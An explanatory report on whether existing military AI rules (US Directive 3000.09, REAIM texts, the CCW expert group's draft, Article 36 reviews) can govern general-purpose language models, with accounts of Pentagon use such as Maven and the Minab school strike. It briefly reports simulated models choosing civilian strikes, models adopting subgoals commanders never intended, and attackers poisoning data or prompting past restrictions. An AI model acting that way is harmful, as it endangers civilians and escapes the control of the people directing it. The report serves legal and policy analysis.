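# Military AI norms and general-purpose frontier models

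## What do existing military AI norms require, and what is a general-purpose model?

Military AI norms are the laws, policies and political commitments that govern how armed forces develop and use artificial intelligence. The oldest are the rules of international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, which were not written for AI and apply whatever weapon is used. They require every party to a war to distinguish civilians from combatants (distinction), to refrain from attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military gain (proportionality), and to take practical steps to spare civilians (precautions in attack). Governments have also spent more than a decade writing texts specifically about autonomous and AI-enabled systems. Most of these concern autonomous weapons, which can select and strike a target without a person choosing it. A few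 newer texts also cover decision-support systems, which are software that informs or recommends military decisions formally made by a person.

Armed forces now use general-purpose large language models and agents built on them. These are the same products that companies use to write code and answer customers, or close variants of them. Governments, developers and lawyers disagree about whether earlier rules, drafted with missiles and narrow decision aids in mind, can govern these systems.

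### Models, weights and agents

A model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The developer starts with billions of numbers, runs data through them, and repeatedly adjusts them to improve the output. The finished numbers are the model's weights, and whoever holds them can run and alter the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own or a partner's servers and sell access. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight.

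A general-purpose model is trained on broad data and can be used for many tasks. The most familiar example is the large language model, which learns to predict the next fragment of text and is then trained further to follow instructions. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so which models count as frontier models changes every few months. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more, usually on a much smaller set of data, to fit it to a job or change its behaviour. An army might fine-tune a model on its own doctrine manuals, or to stop it refusing requests that the developer trained it to refuse.

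On its own, a language model only produces output, mostly text. Connecting it to tools, memory and a control loop creates an agent. The surrounding software gives the model a goal, and the model proposes a step, such as a database search. The software carries out the step and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the job is finished or something stops it. The same model weights can therefore be used in a harmless chat window or in an agent with access to operational systems.

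Most military norms were written with a narrower kind of AI in mind, such as a drone's image classifier, which takes frames from one camera and returns a score for "tank". Testers can collect thousands of pictures of tanks, buses and tractors, in dust and in rain, and count the classifier's mistakes. The resulting error rate is meaningful because the classifier has one job and the testers know what it is.

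A language model has no such natural test. Its input can be anything a person can type, including text that an adversary has planted in a document for the model to read. Its uses range from translation to writing software to ranking targets, and a good score on one is weak evidence about another. The software normally picks each fragment of text partly at random, so the same question asked twice may get two different replies, and in an agent one odd early step can change every later one. A supplier outside the armed forces may also replace the model, retrain it or adjust its filters, and the customer's earlier test results would then describe a version no longer in service.

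Classifiers also fail on unfamiliar input, and a military customer can insist on a frozen version of a language model running on its own servers, so the contrast between the two shouldn't be overstated. They still differ in that a classifier's purpose can be stated briefly, while a language model's depends on who is using it at the time.

### What the main instruments require

The most detailed rules bind only one country's forces. They are in US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and was reissued in January 2023. Its scope clause, reprinted by the think tank CNAS (2023), covers the design, acquisition, testing and use of "autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems", including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. The directive sets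 conditions on these weapons but does not ban them, contrary to much news coverage, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out. Systems must work as anticipated in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. They must also finish an engagement within the time and area that the commander intended, or else break it off or go back to the operator. The Congressional Research Service adds that if a system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning, the system must be tested and evaluated again. The directive is an internal order, so it binds the department, which can also rewrite it. It does not cover a language model that summarises intelligence and forms no part of a weapon.

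The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a US initiative, is much broader and covers all military AI capabilities. In a submission to the UN, the United States said the declaration's ten measures apply "across the full range of military applications of AI". They include legal review, senior oversight of high-consequence applications, and testing against explicit, well-defined uses. A state's endorsement is political and creates no legal duty.

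The outcome documents of REAIM, a series of state-led summits on responsible AI in the military domain that companies, academics and civil society also attend, are equally broad and equally non-binding. The Hague summit produced a Call to Action in 2023, Seoul a Blueprint for Action in 2024, and A Coruña, in Spain, the Pathways to Action in February 2026. The 2026 text does not contain the phrase "language model", but two of its paragraphs are more relevant to the subject than anything in the older instruments. One says that decision-support systems should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", with the degree of human involvement depending on factors such as the context, the function and the user's fatigue. The other concerns assurance, the work of establishing that a system does what it should. It says states should anticipate "fast capability advances that may outpace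 assurance methods", including artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. The rest of the document relies heavily on testing, yet the text provides no fallback if testing can't keep up with those advances.

REAIM participants also called for legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons and methods of warfare, training before operational use, risk assessments that officials update as systems change, audit trails, and a named official in each government responsible for military AI. They only invited "all stakeholders" to take these steps, so the steps are not binding.

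Thirty-five states endorsed the 2026 Pathways to Action at the summit, and later counts give 39 or more because states kept joining. Neither count includes the United States or China, although both had endorsed the 2023 Call to Action and the United States had also endorsed the 2024 Blueprint. Without them, the 2026 document has the weakest backing of the series, though it is the most relevant.

General Assembly resolution 80/58, adopted in 2025, follows resolution 79/239 of 2024 and has the same title, "Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace and security". It covers the whole military domain, including decision aids, and has the legal force of a recommendation. It matters mainly because it states that international law applies throughout the life of a military AI system and keeps the subject on the UN's agenda. It sets no standard that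 a particular model could pass or fail.

### The expert group's text and the November conference

The closest thing to a draft treaty comes from Geneva and concerns weapons. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework treaty with separate protocols on particular arms. In 2023 its parties instructed a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Netherlands, which chaired the group, circulated a "rolling text" and revised it session by session. In September 2025, forty-two states declared that they would negotiate on the basis of that text. A year later, Automated Decision Research counted more than seventy states in support.

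The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) illustrates what these norms require. Under the draft, states may not use an autonomous weapon whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" is necessary, including a responsible chain of command, limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements, and a way to switch the weapon off in time. The weapon must not be able to change its own mission parameters significantly without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". States should review a weapon again if a modification significantly affects how it finds and engages targets.

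By July 2026 the draft also called for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) records in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC thought the draft was strong enough to start treaty negotiations on, but that it should also ban autonomous weapons that target people and restore a limit from earlier versions, which had confined autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships.

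The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, one day after a revised draft was circulated, according to the document list of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as any "combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and lethally engage a target without intervention by a human operator. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), written about that summer's draft, treats selection without human intervention as the core of the definition. A language model that drafts a target list falls outside the definition on that reading if an officer actually chooses the target.

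Delegations that joined the consensus understood the text differently. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Türkiye accepted it as a "technical reference" and stated for the record that its mentions of control and human judgment set no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law. The United States had long argued that the group did not need a working definition of autonomous weapons because that law governs the use of any weapon, but it came to accept that disagreement over the definition was leading delegations towards different outcomes. The case for relying on existing law is stronger than its critics tend to admit, because if that law really covers every weapon, a new text adds little besides clarity. The ICRC answers that autonomous weapons raise problems existing law may not adequately address, so some of the new rules have to go beyond it.

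The convention's Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, had to decide what to do with the report. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed opening negotiations. The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any party can block a proposal. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed during the last night. A majority had at first supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By two in the morning the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both phrases had been removed. Løvold's conclusion that Russia and the United States got what they wanted should be read with some caution, because Løvold writes for Lex International, which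 campaigns for a treaty.

States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Any accord could be legally binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). For now, the expert group's text is not binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty.

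### What the texts take for granted

These instruments differ in what they cover and in their legal force, but they rest on much the same three assumptions about the technology they regulate. Each assumption holds less well for a general-purpose model.

Existing military AI norms assume a bounded system, meaning that someone can draw a line around the weapon or tool, test what is inside and hold a commander responsible for it. The December 2025 draft drew such a line by covering only "functionally integrated" components, but the final report drops the phrase. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, Aurel Sari argues that this change matters more than the group's chair acknowledged. In a network of sensors, analytical software and launchers, the nodes that spot a target, validate it and fire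 may change from one engagement to the next. The weapon system then has no fixed set of components, and it may be impossible to say in advance what it includes. On a literal reading, assets that are not weapons could become components of one, and so perhaps subject to the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons. The post does not discuss language models, but a model that serves a hundred military offices over a network could clearly raise the same problem. Whether a norm should apply to the model, the system or the use is a separate question.

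These norms also assume that a system has a known purpose. The REAIM text ties each system to "defined use cases for which they have been tested and validated". The US directive requires a weapon to function "as anticipated", and the GGE on LAWS draft calls for a weapon's capabilities and limits to be understood "in their expected use". This assumption is right for a guided munition. A ministry could in principle approve a language model for translation only, but it would then have to stop people from using the model for other things, a problem it doesn't have with munitions.

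Finally, they assume that the state controls the design. The REAIM phrase is "responsible by design", with principles built in from the earliest planning stages and military personnel taking part in development and testing. Under the GGE on LAWS draft, prohibitions and requirements are likewise to be taken into account in "design, development, and use". But a company does most of the design work on a commercial model before the ministry signs a contract, and does it with other customers in mind. The GGE draft partly addresses purchased technology by placing legal review at the "acquisition, or adoption" of a weapon as well as at its development. A government can also decline to buy, and it can review modifications, as the draft recommends, provided the supplier discloses them.

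## What do armed forces use these models for?

Nearly all public information about military use of general-purpose models concerns the United States, where most users use them for office work. The models also help with intelligence and targeting, including in the 2026 war with Iran. There is less solid evidence for uses closer to a strike. Officials and suppliers have confirmed on the record that office staff use chatbots, but much of what is known about targeting comes from unnamed officials and unpublished documents. Systems for controlling drone fleets with plain-language commands are still in development.

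### The American strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself. The memo lists seven projects. Agent Network is to develop agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain runs from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result). Enterprise Agents is to develop agents for office workflows, and GenAI.mil gives three million soldiers and civilians access to commercial models. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology firms to try out new ways of fighting, and Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Open Arsenal is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", and Project Grant concerns deterrence. Hegseth wanted a first demonstration of each project within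 six months.

In the memo, Hegseth also ordered officials to arrange with suppliers for the newest models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. The memo lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, and a monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth reasoned that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means the degree to which a model does what people intend.

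This is hard to reconcile with the norms' reliance on testing for defined uses, because a month is a short time to test a model with hundreds of uses. Because Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, the memo's wording might even extend the board's power to it, though Hegseth did not mention the directive. The memo also required officials to put "any lawful use" clauses into AI contracts, which soon led to a dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

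### Office work, translation and cyber defence

GenAI.mil is the best-documented military use of these models. According to the Air Force's Personnel Center, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, it opened in December 2025 with a special version of Google's Gemini that may handle controlled unclassified information (material that is sensitive but not secret). The strategy promised such tools "at all classification levels", which would include secret material.

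The Pentagon's AI users grew from 80,000 in December to 1.5 million by June, according to Emil Michael, its chief technology officer (DefenseScoop, 2026). Michael attributed the slow start to confusion about where to find the tool and what the rules were, but said "we just blew through that" (The Next Web, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). The total had reached 1.7 million by the end of August, when the department announced that military versions of ChatGPT and Grok would join Gemini (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had announced the ChatGPT version in February, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). A first integration presumably takes longer than an update, but six months is still much longer than 30 days.

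The number of users probably overstates how much the forces depend on the platform. In May, CDO Magazine (2026) relayed official figures of 1.3 million users, 57 million prompts and 870,000 agent sessions. That is about 44 prompts and less than one agent session per user over roughly five months. Users can chat, upload documents and ask questions about them, and run longer research tasks on the web. One contracting officer at Fort Hood, in Texas, uses it to speed up contract support. The published figures are not broken down by task, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the traffic is translation, which would be an obvious use and is something language models do well.

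The confirmed uses in cyber operations are defensive. OpenAI acknowledges working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to help cyber defenders. An armed force that used a commercial model to attack networks would have good reason to hide it, so the lack of confirmed offensive use is only weak evidence that it isn't happening.

### Intelligence, planning and target work

American targeting staff get access to language models mainly through the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system built by the data company Palantir. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank whose researchers saw unpublished Palantir documents. Project Maven began in 2017. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor. The system had about 20,000 users in May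 2025 and more than 100,000 by September 2026, according to a Pentagon official's remarks reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

Maven gathers satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents onto one map. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. A user selects a box, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike it, accounting for time, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same program. Staff used to do this across eight or nine separate systems.

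None of those steps needs a language model. The vision models are narrow classifiers, the kind the older norms were written for. Language models came later, through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, and let users ask the system questions in ordinary English. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that the language models help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and draft possible courses of action, and that they find patterns across thousands of detections. The Palantir documents also list a tool for analysing uploaded files and a studio for building assistants. This is decent evidence that language models summarise intelligence and support planning inside Maven, but how far officers rely on the output is unknown.

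In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps reportedly matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. An unnamed official told Manson that language models had made targeting another five times faster. These figures measure output per person and do not account for errors. CSIS states that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rates to support this.

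Agent Network, which the department announced in June 2026, goes further. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, its agents "continuously scan" intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. Palantir and a smaller firm, Lumbra, supply the technology, and the commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe are partners. The department says the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". If that is accurate, the network would fall outside the Geneva expert group's definition of an autonomous weapon. This role is also narrower than January's "kill chain execution", and the department has not explained whether it scaled back its plans or will add the later steps. The announcement describes testing as still to come, and there is no public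 record of the network's performance.

Drone tasking is at an earlier stage. In January the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, offered up to $100 million for software that turns a commander's voice, text or touch into orders for a fleet of unmanned vehicles (*DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026). Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, whose Defense Autonomous Warfare Group is a partner in the contest, wanted people to command "through plain language" instead of menus. The notice does not specify language models, though it is hard to see what else would work. The contest's five phases begin with code alone and end with what the Pentagon calls "launch to termination", according to DroneDJ (2026). The organisers do not appear to have announced a winner.

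### Claude and Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times as many as CSIS thinks they could have struck before the system existed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a total of 13,000 after a month. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed in March that the forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" but did not say which.

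A thousand targets in a day is about one every minute and a half. Officers could have spent longer than that on each, because many people work in parallel and planners normally prepare opening strikes well ahead. But the pace worries Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, who told O'Connor that the time operators have to review a target is "exceedingly small".

Claude was the language model inside Maven. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks, under a partnership with Palantir announced in November 2024. In March 2026, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, acknowledged that his company's products were integrated with Anthropic's. The evidence for Claude's role in the war itself comes from press reports, mainly one in the Washington Post, which The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) relayed to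 readers abroad.

Accounts differ on what Claude did in Iran. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Claude "suggested roughly 1,000 targets on day one". The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News, in *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, that Claude was used extensively in Iran but did not draw up target lists. These last two accounts fit better with how Maven works, since the vision models do the detecting and the figure of 1,000 is for the whole system. The distinction may matter less than it seems, though, because a model that picks out which of several thousand detections deserve attention has considerable influence over the final list.

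Claude may not have been the only model used in the war. Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk's Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes* reports that US government lawyers told a court in a June brief that the Pentagon was using Grok in Project Maven against Iran. If that account is right, the official confirmation of Grok's use is firmer than anything on the record about Claude's role.

### The strike on the school in Minab

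On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Counts of the dead vary. O'Connor gives 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers. US officials have told several news organisations that the missiles were American, and the public evidence is consistent with this. But the Associated Press (2026) noted that by July the administration had neither directly accepted the blame nor released an investigation. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November.

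Outdated information reportedly caused the strike. The school stood on a military base, but satellite images showed that walls and a separate entrance had since been added, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years before, but the analyst's note never reached the targeting database, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited by The Decoder. Three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", staff had ignored repeated warnings from the Pentagon's target-development platform to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

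Officials' accounts of AI's role in the Minab strike have shifted. In March they told the New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and human error a likely one. In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg about a series of preventable failures, including overreliance on Palantir's technology, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to a secondhand summary in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The later account deserves more weight because it comes from people inside the review, although they are also anonymous. The two accounts could both be true if people failed to update a record, the software passed it along, and other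 people trusted the software.

Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The head of its British business has argued that militaries decide how to use AI in targeting, MyJoyOnline reported. By November the company was emphasising civilian protection to its customers, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians and so don't get them.

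No public evidence shows what part, if any, a language model played. "Maven recommended the site" could mean that a vision model flagged a building, that an algorithm ranked it highly, or just that an old database entry appeared on screen. A language model could have done harm by omitting a warning from its summary of the file, but no one has published the logs that would show whether it did. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had, if any. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, and an official told CNN that the delay since then reflected failures going back years.

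David Petraeus, the retired US general, believes a human made the final decision. The strike killed more than 150 people even though, if he is right, it met the norms' simplest requirement, that a person and not a machine should decide.

### Other armed forces

Much less is publicly known about other countries, partly because the Pentagon advertises its AI projects and most defence ministries do not. CSIS lists NATO allies among Maven's users but does not say which language models they can use through it. In September 2025, Britain's defence ministry announced a partnership with Palantir that covers planning and targeting, and France's armed forces ministry has a framework agreement with Mistral, a French developer. Both arrangements are confirmed, but neither shows that a language model has helped to choose a target. Israel's military has reportedly used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's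 cloud.

Researchers linked to China's armed forces have published work on adapting open-weight models, which is evidence of experiments, not deployment. In the war in Ukraine, most of the AI that either side has shown publicly is machine vision, an older, narrow kind of AI that helps drones navigate and home in on targets. Russia's use of language models is the hardest to judge because there is little reliable public evidence either way.

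## Should a norm attach to the model, the system or the use?

A rule about military AI could apply to the model, the fielded system or the use. The model is the weights and whatever behaviour training has given them. The fielded system is the model plus the data, prompts, tools, interface and permissions that an armed force or its contractor builds around it. The use is what people do with that system in a particular operation. The three hardly differ for a missile, which has one design and one job. But a general-purpose model can be part of dozens of systems, each with hundreds of uses, so what the rule applies to determines who has to obey it and whether anyone can tell if they did.

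### Rules on the model

A rule on the model would bind the developer, or the ministry that chooses the model. Its main advantage is that officials could apply it before anyone knows which offices will get the model, and one evaluation would serve them all. A U.S. Senate bill, S.4656, contains a legal category of this kind. For the Defense Department's purposes, it defines a "frontier artificial intelligence model" as a general-purpose, foundation or other large-scale model that the secretary designates. This definition is flexible, but it lets the department, as the customer, decide which of its own models are covered.

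Attaching a norm to the model makes sense only if models differ in ways that matter in war. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested whether they do in 90 simulated crises, 30 each for OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. In each run, six copies of one model played six invented countries over 14 turns of an air war set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Each turn, a country could take up to three actions from a menu of 30, of which 15 were strikes. Five of the strikes were on military targets, such as an airbase, five on what Drinkall calls dual-use targets, such as a railway station, and five on plainly civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Attacking a place with both civilian and military functions can be lawful only if it qualifies as a military objective.

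Drinkall used four measures. Two count the civilian and dual-use strikes in an average run. The other two estimate how many civilians those strikes would kill, on average and in each run's worst strike. The death estimates come from past attacks on similar places and range from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area.

| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run (95% confidence interval) | Dual-use strikes per run |
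|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 (2.03 to 4.91) | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 (0.41 to 2.59) | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 (0.11 to 1.69) | 14.77 |

GPT-4o and Gemini were both clearly less likely than Llama to hit any civilian target. In the number of civilian strikes, only the difference between Gemini and Llama remained significant after statistical correction, and the models did not differ significantly on dual-use strikes. Region made little difference. Across the three models, the expected deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, which is a concern for anyone planning to let a model revise a plan over many rounds.

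Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing a legal and moral risk profile. That seems right for these three models in this game. But the six countries could take up to 252 actions in a run, and Llama's civilian strikes made up about 1.4% of that maximum, although even one strike on a hospital is serious. Half of the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall admits may have encouraged aggression, and there was no human baseline, so we don't know whether human officers would have done better. The models were also ordinary commercial versions, and all three developers have since released newer ones, so the ranking doesn't show how the models an armed force could buy in December 2026 would compare.

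The experiment used the same prompts, menu and scenario throughout, so it compared three small systems that differed only in the model. A different menu would probably have changed the results. A certificate for the model alone would therefore give a targeting officer rather little information about the software they use.

A rule attached to the model also covers far too much, since it applies equally to payroll and to air strikes. Limiting it to frontier models would exclude systems such as Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that Scale AI fine-tuned for military planning. Llama 3 is now far behind the frontier, but Defense Llama could still propose a strike. As Drinkall points out, humanitarian law addresses people. A model cannot break it, so any legal duty has to fall on whoever builds, buys or uses the model.

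### Rules on the system

A rule on the system starts from what an armed force has built, including where the model's output goes. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes experimental programmes that connect decision support to fire control, so that the software automatically cues a weapon for its human user. In such a system, a wrong output can lead to a shot with very little in between.

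A rule attached to the system would bind the state that fields it and, through contracts, the firm that assembles it. Officials can check compliance at purchase, when there is a product to test and the supplier has a financial reason to cooperate. Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026) defends slow military procurement because armed forces use the process to verify that a system is safe and fit for service, and compressing it removes the opportunity to do so.

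International law already has a procedure of this type. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states are parties, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 known to conduct such reviews. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol but review weapons anyway, the United States as a matter of policy.

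A reviewer first asks whether Article 36 applies, then whether a specific rule bans the item, and then whether a general rule bans or restricts it. The reviewer judges the item by its normal or expected use, not by possible misuse, and can attach conditions to approval. Buchan imagines a driverless vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that tells soldiers from civilians reliably at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less reliably otherwise. The reviewer could approve it and give commanders a checklist. For a language model, the checklist would have to name tasks instead of weather, for example by allowing the model to summarise reports but not to rank targets, which would turn a rule on the system into a rule on use.

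A buyer cannot skip the review because the supplier vouches for the product. Buchan is firm that the acquiring state must conduct its own.

### Is a language model a "means or method of warfare"?

Article 36 leaves its three key terms undefined, so its scope depends on how lawyers read them. In Buchan's account, a weapon is an instrument for conducting attacks, including any integral element of a weapon system. A language model on a server is not a weapon in this sense, but a model that turns a commander's speech into instructions for an armed drone is probably an integral element of a weapon system.

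"Means" is a wider term that includes equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. Buchan applies this to Lavender and Gospel, the Israeli systems that propose people and buildings as targets, and concludes that both are means of warfare even though humans make the final decision. Software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate is not a means of warfare. Neither Israeli system is a general-purpose model, but the same reasoning applies to such models because it depends on the software's role, not on how it was built. The language model inside Maven would therefore be a means of warfare if its output is used in choosing targets.

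A "method" is the way a force systematically uses its weapons or means, such as high-altitude bombing. The term does not cover the tactics of particular units. If an army routinely had a language model draft its target lists, that routine might be a method, but one captain's improvised use of a chatbot would not be.

On the better, though unsettled, reading, a general-purpose model is not in itself a means of warfare but becomes part of one when an armed force gives it a role in targeting. Blanchard and Bruun found it unclear how far Article 36 covers decision-support systems, and especially components such as critical software. They report the ICRC's position that such a system counts as a means of warfare when it is integrated into a weapon platform, and as a method when it influences how weapons are used. States have not addressed the question systematically. The United States, whose military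 use of language models is the best documented, has one of the narrower review duties because it reviews only weapons and weapon systems.

Even the generous reading of the duty to review does not cover an office chatbot that is later used for targeting. Suppose that a ministry buys a model for paperwork, and an intelligence officer uploads a stack of reports and asks which of four buildings is most likely to be the headquarters. The expected use was paperwork, so no reviewer considered targeting. Buchan's treatment of police software suggests when the duty should begin: a state that develops surveillance software for law enforcement must review it once it decides that the software has a military application. Here, an officer in a hurry used the model for targeting without the state ever making such a decision.

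Several lawyers would address this by widening the review. Klonowska (2022) proposes reviewing all "technologies of warfare", because the choice of these tools may affect offensive capability as much as the choice of weapons. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja recommend a functional approach, in which reviewers focus less on a capability's label and more on what it does and whether international law regulates any of it. Opinio Juris' *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (2026) identifies another legal basis in Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, under which states undertake to respect humanitarian law and ensure respect for it. The article is not limited to weapons, means and methods, or to the period before use, and it binds states that never joined the protocol. Buchan agrees that Common Article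 1 requires reviews but thinks the duty is narrower in other ways, since it covers only humanitarian law and starts only when a state is about to field something.

All of this is sensible in principle, but most states do not seem to review even their missiles, and a duty to review every use of a chatbot could easily become a formality.

### Definitions that look at what the software does

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid the argument over labels by proposing stricter oversight for any military system that meets two criteria. First, the system depends on machine learning to function, in a way that brings typical machine-learning risks such as misidentifying targets, failing in unfamiliar surroundings or drifting after deployment. Second, at least one capability that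 needs machine learning contributes, with some autonomy, to decisions or advice on the use of lethal force. The criteria apply whether or not a human oversees the system.

The word "advice" separates this definition from the Geneva one, which requires the system to select and engage targets itself. Simmons-Edler and colleagues count Defense Llama, Project Maven and Lavender among their examples, alongside armed drones. They call the whole group "AI-powered lethal autonomous weapon systems", an odd name for software that writes advice for officers, and states that have spent a decade arguing over "autonomous" are unlikely to accept it. The criteria are better than the name, because they would exclude a translation tool and include a planning assistant even if the two ran on the same weights. They are hard to apply in borderline cases, since almost any intelligence summary might end up as advice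 on the use of force.

*The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, 2025) examines AI built into the weapon itself. Generative AI, which includes language models, could help a weapon interpret a whole scene, for example by working out why people are running towards an object. It could also turn spoken orders into executable plans and let the weapon adapt to situations its designers never foresaw. But the weapon could misinterpret the scene or the order, or adapt by adopting a subgoal its commander never intended. Attackers could also poison the training data or use prompts to get around the model's restrictions.

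Boulanin thinks that generative AI mostly worsens familiar problems and creates few new ones. In April 2025 he judged that the risks outweighed the benefits, and expected armed forces to start with support functions because the models lacked the reliability that militaries demand of weapon software. Suitable training data is also scarce, since the people who label it may need both military expertise and a security clearance. He thought a pause was defensible but had no political chance. He would presumably say the same of the engineer Mary Cummings's proposal to ban generative AI in weapon control. He asks for a well-defined use case and thorough testing for that case. This is a rule on the system, and it suits a drone's voice interface much better than a chatbot bought by a ministry, since the chatbot has no particular use case.

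### When the supplier updates the model

Buchan thinks an item already reviewed becomes "new" again, and needs another review, after a material change. A state would have to repeat the review if engineers modified software that defends its own networks so that it could pursue attackers into theirs, but not if they made a drone lighter to save fuel. *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of the law on cyber operations, draws a similar distinction between significant and minor changes, and the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* applies that distinction to AI. Australia would go further and review autonomous weapons throughout their service life.

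These tests work best when a change alters a system's purpose. When a supplier updates a language model, the system's purpose stays the same but its answers change, perhaps in ways the supplier has not noticed. Drinkall's results suggest that replacing the model can matter even when everything around it stays the same. However, those results come from comparing rival companies' products, and two versions from one company may differ less.

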